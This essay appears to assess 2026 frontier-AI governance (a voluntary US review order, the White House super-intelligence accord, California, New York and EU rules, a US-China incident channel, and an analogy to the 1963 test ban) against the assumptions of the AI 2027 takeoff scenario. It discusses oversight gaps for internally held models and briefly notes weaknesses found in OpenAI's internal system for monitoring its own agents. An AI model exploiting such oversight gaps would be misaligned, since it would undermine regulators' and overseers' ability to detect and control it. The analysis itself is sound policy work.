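The American government moved from almost no federal oversight of frontier models to voluntary oversight. In May 2026, President Trump cancelled a signing event for an executive order on reviewing frontier models. According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters that the United States was ahead of everyone and that he didn't want to risk that lead. Soon afterwards he signed a weaker version without ceremony. The signed order gave the government 30 days to examine a model before release, down from 90 in a draft. PPC Land (2026) reports that industry and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the White House on AI, had objected to the longer period.

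The June order addresses the problem of governments learning late, but participation is voluntary and the review comes just before a model's public release. A company could comply with the order while keeping a model for its own research and never showing it to anyone, so the review could miss a takeoff that began inside the company. OpenBrain's promise to British officials in *AI 2027* has the same gap.

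The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, goes further in this respect. (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because, he says, "artificial" means fake.) Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment.
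- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories include all five American firms in the August table of the Epoch index. But the document is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It sets no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and, to a large extent, how. The auditor reports to the company's board, and officials may hear nothing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

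The accord now has some deadlines. On 3 December, administration officials met the signatories to discuss how to carry it out. By the end of the year, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a process for internal controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have the board committees meet, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, so these promises are easier to verify than most pledges about AI.

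Four months from signature to working oversight is quick for an arrangement between a government and six companies, and at the present pace of AI progress the first audits could still be useful. In *AI 2027*, however, OpenBrain's research multiplier rises from 10 to 50 in the three months to September. If real progress were that fast, the first audits would cover models the companies had already replaced.

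Some evidence also suggests that officials now hear about AI advances while they can still respond. At the December meeting, the White House repeated its assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. Even if that assessment is wrong, someone in government had looked at the discoveries, whereas the fictional British officials in *AI 2027* never get to look at the advances in their scenario.

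### Laws in the states and in Europe

Binding rules on frontier AI have come from state governments, with laws passed in California, New York and Illinois. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. Mother Jones reports that state laws are slowly starting to require independent audits.

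One part of California's law bears directly on takeoff. It requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This is the only American rule described here that covers models that are never released to customers. Its weakness is that companies assess the risks and write the summaries themselves. The maximum fine, $1 million per violation, is also small for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, although the harm to its reputation from a public violation might be greater.

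The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce serious risks and, if necessary, restrict the model or remove it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. In the "Big AI" scenario, American companies make the EU back down by threatening to leave. A dispute over one of these powers would be a good test of whether such threats work.

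But the rules apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so a model that an American company keeps for its own research may not be covered. Enforcement also requires staff who understand the models. Chatham House reports that the EU allocated €1 billion to enforcing and implementing the AI Act, and that Britain's first two-year budget for its AI safety institute, £100 million, was less than the major laboratories spend in a week. Regulators mostly lack the computing power to evaluate frontier models themselves and depend on what companies report or allow them to see.

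Chatham House is also sceptical of European influence. France and Germany lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for the most general models, and few governments outside Europe have copied the law. Most major AI companies have accepted the accompanying code of practice, but it is not binding. But a company that adopts a safety procedure for European regulators will probably use it on the same model elsewhere, since it doesn't train a separate frontier model for Europe. The assumption that other countries have no say is therefore too strong, at least for products.

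### Washington and Beijing

The main evidence about coordination between states is the dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September. The two governments' accounts of the agreement largely match. Mint reports that China listed both the dialogue and the channel in an eight-point consensus and scheduled the next round of talks for November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

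The channel needs reporting rules as well as a telephone line. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. A warning has its intended effect only if a company notices an incident, reports it and persuades its government to pass on the warning, and the other government believes it. If each step works 80 per cent of the time, all four succeed only 41 per cent of the time (0.8^4). Companies in California already have a duty to report, but they report to a state emergency office, which is not an obvious counterpart for the Chinese government.

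By mid-November, seven weeks after the agreement, the channel was not yet working, and communication still depended on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The hotline between Washington and Moscow, which needed only a cable and some teleprinters, took ten weeks from signature to operation in 1963, so the delay isn't alarming in itself.

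President Trump was more discouraging after the September summit, telling reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the American lead at a year or more and said that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Data on public models suggest a lead of four to seven months. Trump refused to stop because he thought the American lead was long, whereas OpenBrain's committee refuses because its lead is too short. If a long lead and a short lead are both reasons to continue, measuring the lead would not change the decision.

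Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more cooperative in a speech on 10 November, but he did not commit to slowing development. The Straits Times reports that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and to keep human judgement in command of the technology. Shared testing methods could be the most valuable part of the dialogue, because two governments cannot inspect each other's models for a dangerous capability until they agree on what counts as one.

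#### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. According to the Chinese account, they promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that they announced no major breakthrough. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. This fell far short of the arms control treaty that the fictional Chinese government wants in *AI 2027*.

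Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports both remarks and adds that the White House had yet to publish its account of the meeting. The two positions are compatible if each country writes its own rules, but such rules would not assure either government that the other was following them.

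The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. The agreement doesn't limit how capable AI may become. It would also be extremely hard to verify, because an inspector could see that an officer was at a console but not whether the officer was making any decisions.

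Competition over chips continued throughout. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department announced licence requirements for advanced AI chips going to five countries, to stop Chinese firms from using them in data centres abroad. China threatened countermeasures. An economist told CNA that safety talks had probably become less likely, partly because officials in Beijing saw infighting in Washington and didn't know whom to talk to. *AI 2027* treats each government as a single actor, so it leaves out this obstacle.

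American politics may also change. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November, and one Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. The new majority can hold hearings and demand documents, but a binding limit would be much harder to pass because the president could veto it.

The record so far fits the scenarios, but nearly everyone would have predicted it. Rival powers seldom sign arms control agreements in any given two-year period, so the absence of a treaty is only weak evidence that they can't agree. It is almost no evidence about whether they could verify an agreement. The scenarios' assumption about verification is untested because there is no agreement yet for inspectors to check.

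### Everyone else

Other governments have tried to influence frontier AI development through international summits. The United States and China both signed a joint declaration on AI's risks at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. At the Seoul summit, the companies made the pledges that Anthropic later weakened. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. New Delhi hosted the next meeting, the "AI Impact Summit", in February 2026, and its agenda gave more attention to spreading the benefits of AI. The summits have continued but moved away from limiting the most capable systems. Their most useful product is probably the International AI Safety Report, which gives governments a common account of the evidence.

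The United Nations set up two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess evidence on non-military AI but don't prescribe policy. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, although the United States voted against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, and its first session is planned for Geneva in July 2026. Chatham House thinks the UN generally cannot override states on technology, lacks the speed and expertise to keep up, and risks settling for the least that everyone will accept. That seems fair. Neither body can inspect a data centre or order anyone to stop, though the panel might help countries agree on what a dangerous result looks like.

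Many countries have chosen to join one of the leading powers. In mid-November, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and Singapore, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. They agreed to act together against theft, smuggling and economic coercion, but the declaration doesn't limit how capable AI may become. A Chinese spokesperson criticised "closed, exclusive groupings".

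Singapore's experience shows how little influence this brought. The State Department announced the declaration on a Sunday, and the next day the Commerce Department listed Singapore among five countries whose imports of advanced AI chips would need a licence. Singapore may have received private concessions, and a licence requirement is not a ban. But a partner that could shape American policy would probably have avoided the requirement, and it is hard to imagine Singapore persuading Washington to slow its AI companies.

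### The test ban of 1963

Rivals have agreed to limit a dangerous technology before. In October 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened talks in Geneva on ending nuclear tests, and all three soon stopped testing without a treaty. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The Cuban missile crisis came a year later. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and on 5 August the three governments signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

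The governments took four years and nine months from the opening of the Geneva talks to reach an agreement. The last round took less than two weeks, because the diplomats had already worked through the technical questions and the leaders now wanted an agreement.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty needed no inspectors. A nuclear explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris across borders, which is how American aircraft detected the first Soviet bomb in 1949. Underground tests were harder to verify because analysts could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three, so the treaty left out underground tests. Both countries then moved their testing underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and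 China never signed, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964.

Parts of this history fit the present well. A voluntary pause ended when one party no longer wanted it. The binding agreement came after a frightening crisis, and Chatham House expects the same for AI. Rivals that deeply distrusted each other could still sign a treaty, as long as each could check the other from outside. Earlier technical work kept the final talks short, which supports the argument for studying verification before anyone is ready to sign.

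The comparison with the 1963 test ban fails on the point that matters most for takeoff, because AI research produces nothing like fallout for other countries to detect. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't see what its chips are computing. The nearest equivalent to an atmospheric test is a public release, which any rival can examine by buying access. A treaty modelled on the test ban would restrict releases and leave internal development alone, much as the two governments do in "Diplomacy". Allowing underground tests was tolerable in 1963 because a test could not set off a series of ever better weapons without further human work. In a takeoff, the danger comes from the internal research that such a treaty would still allow.

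In 1963, both superpowers had large arsenals, and neither expected to win the Cold War through more atmospheric nuclear tests. Governments that expect AI to give them a decisive advantage would give up much more by agreeing to limit it. They would also have to restrain private companies, whereas nuclear weapons belonged to the state.

If talks began in September 2026 and took as long as the test ban talks did, they would end in mid-2031. That might be soon enough if takeoff begins in the 2030s, but far too late if the AI Futures Project's current forecasts are right.

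### The assumptions against the record

In the table, "borne out" means only that behaviour up to early December 2026 matched the assumption. The first two rows separate two claims about firms that the scenarios usually combine, because the events of 2026 supported only one of them.

| Assumption | Evidence for | Evidence against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival firms cannot commit to a common slowdown | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause; the White House accord sets no limit on pace | Amodei proposed coordination, and Altman accepted part of his plan | Borne out |
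| A firm will not stop alone while rivals continue | The known pauses lasted only weeks and had a definite repair as their aim | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, and OpenAI shelved a release | Contradicted for short pauses; untested for long ones |
| Rival states cannot verify restraint | Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding on military AI | The two plan to exchange testing methods | Untested, since they have agreed no limit |
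| Governments learn late | The federal review is voluntary and comes before public release, not before internal use | California requires summaries of risks from internal use; the White House has assessed some discoveries | Partly borne out |
| Models are easy to steal | METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, though these concerned its own agents | OpenAI tightened its security in September | Untested in public |
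| A few people decide without outside checks | Companies chose when to pause and resume, and they decide what evaluators see | Evaluators have found and published real weaknesses; external auditors are due by the end of 2026 | Borne out |
| Other countries have no say | The UN bodies cannot enforce anything; Singapore signed a declaration with the United States and faced new chip controls a day later | The EU can fine companies and remove models from its market | Partly borne out |
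| Warnings do not change policy enough | The federal response to the incidents was voluntary, and the United States and China agreed only to talk and to alert each other | Companies changed their security within weeks, and the accord now has deadlines | Partly borne out |
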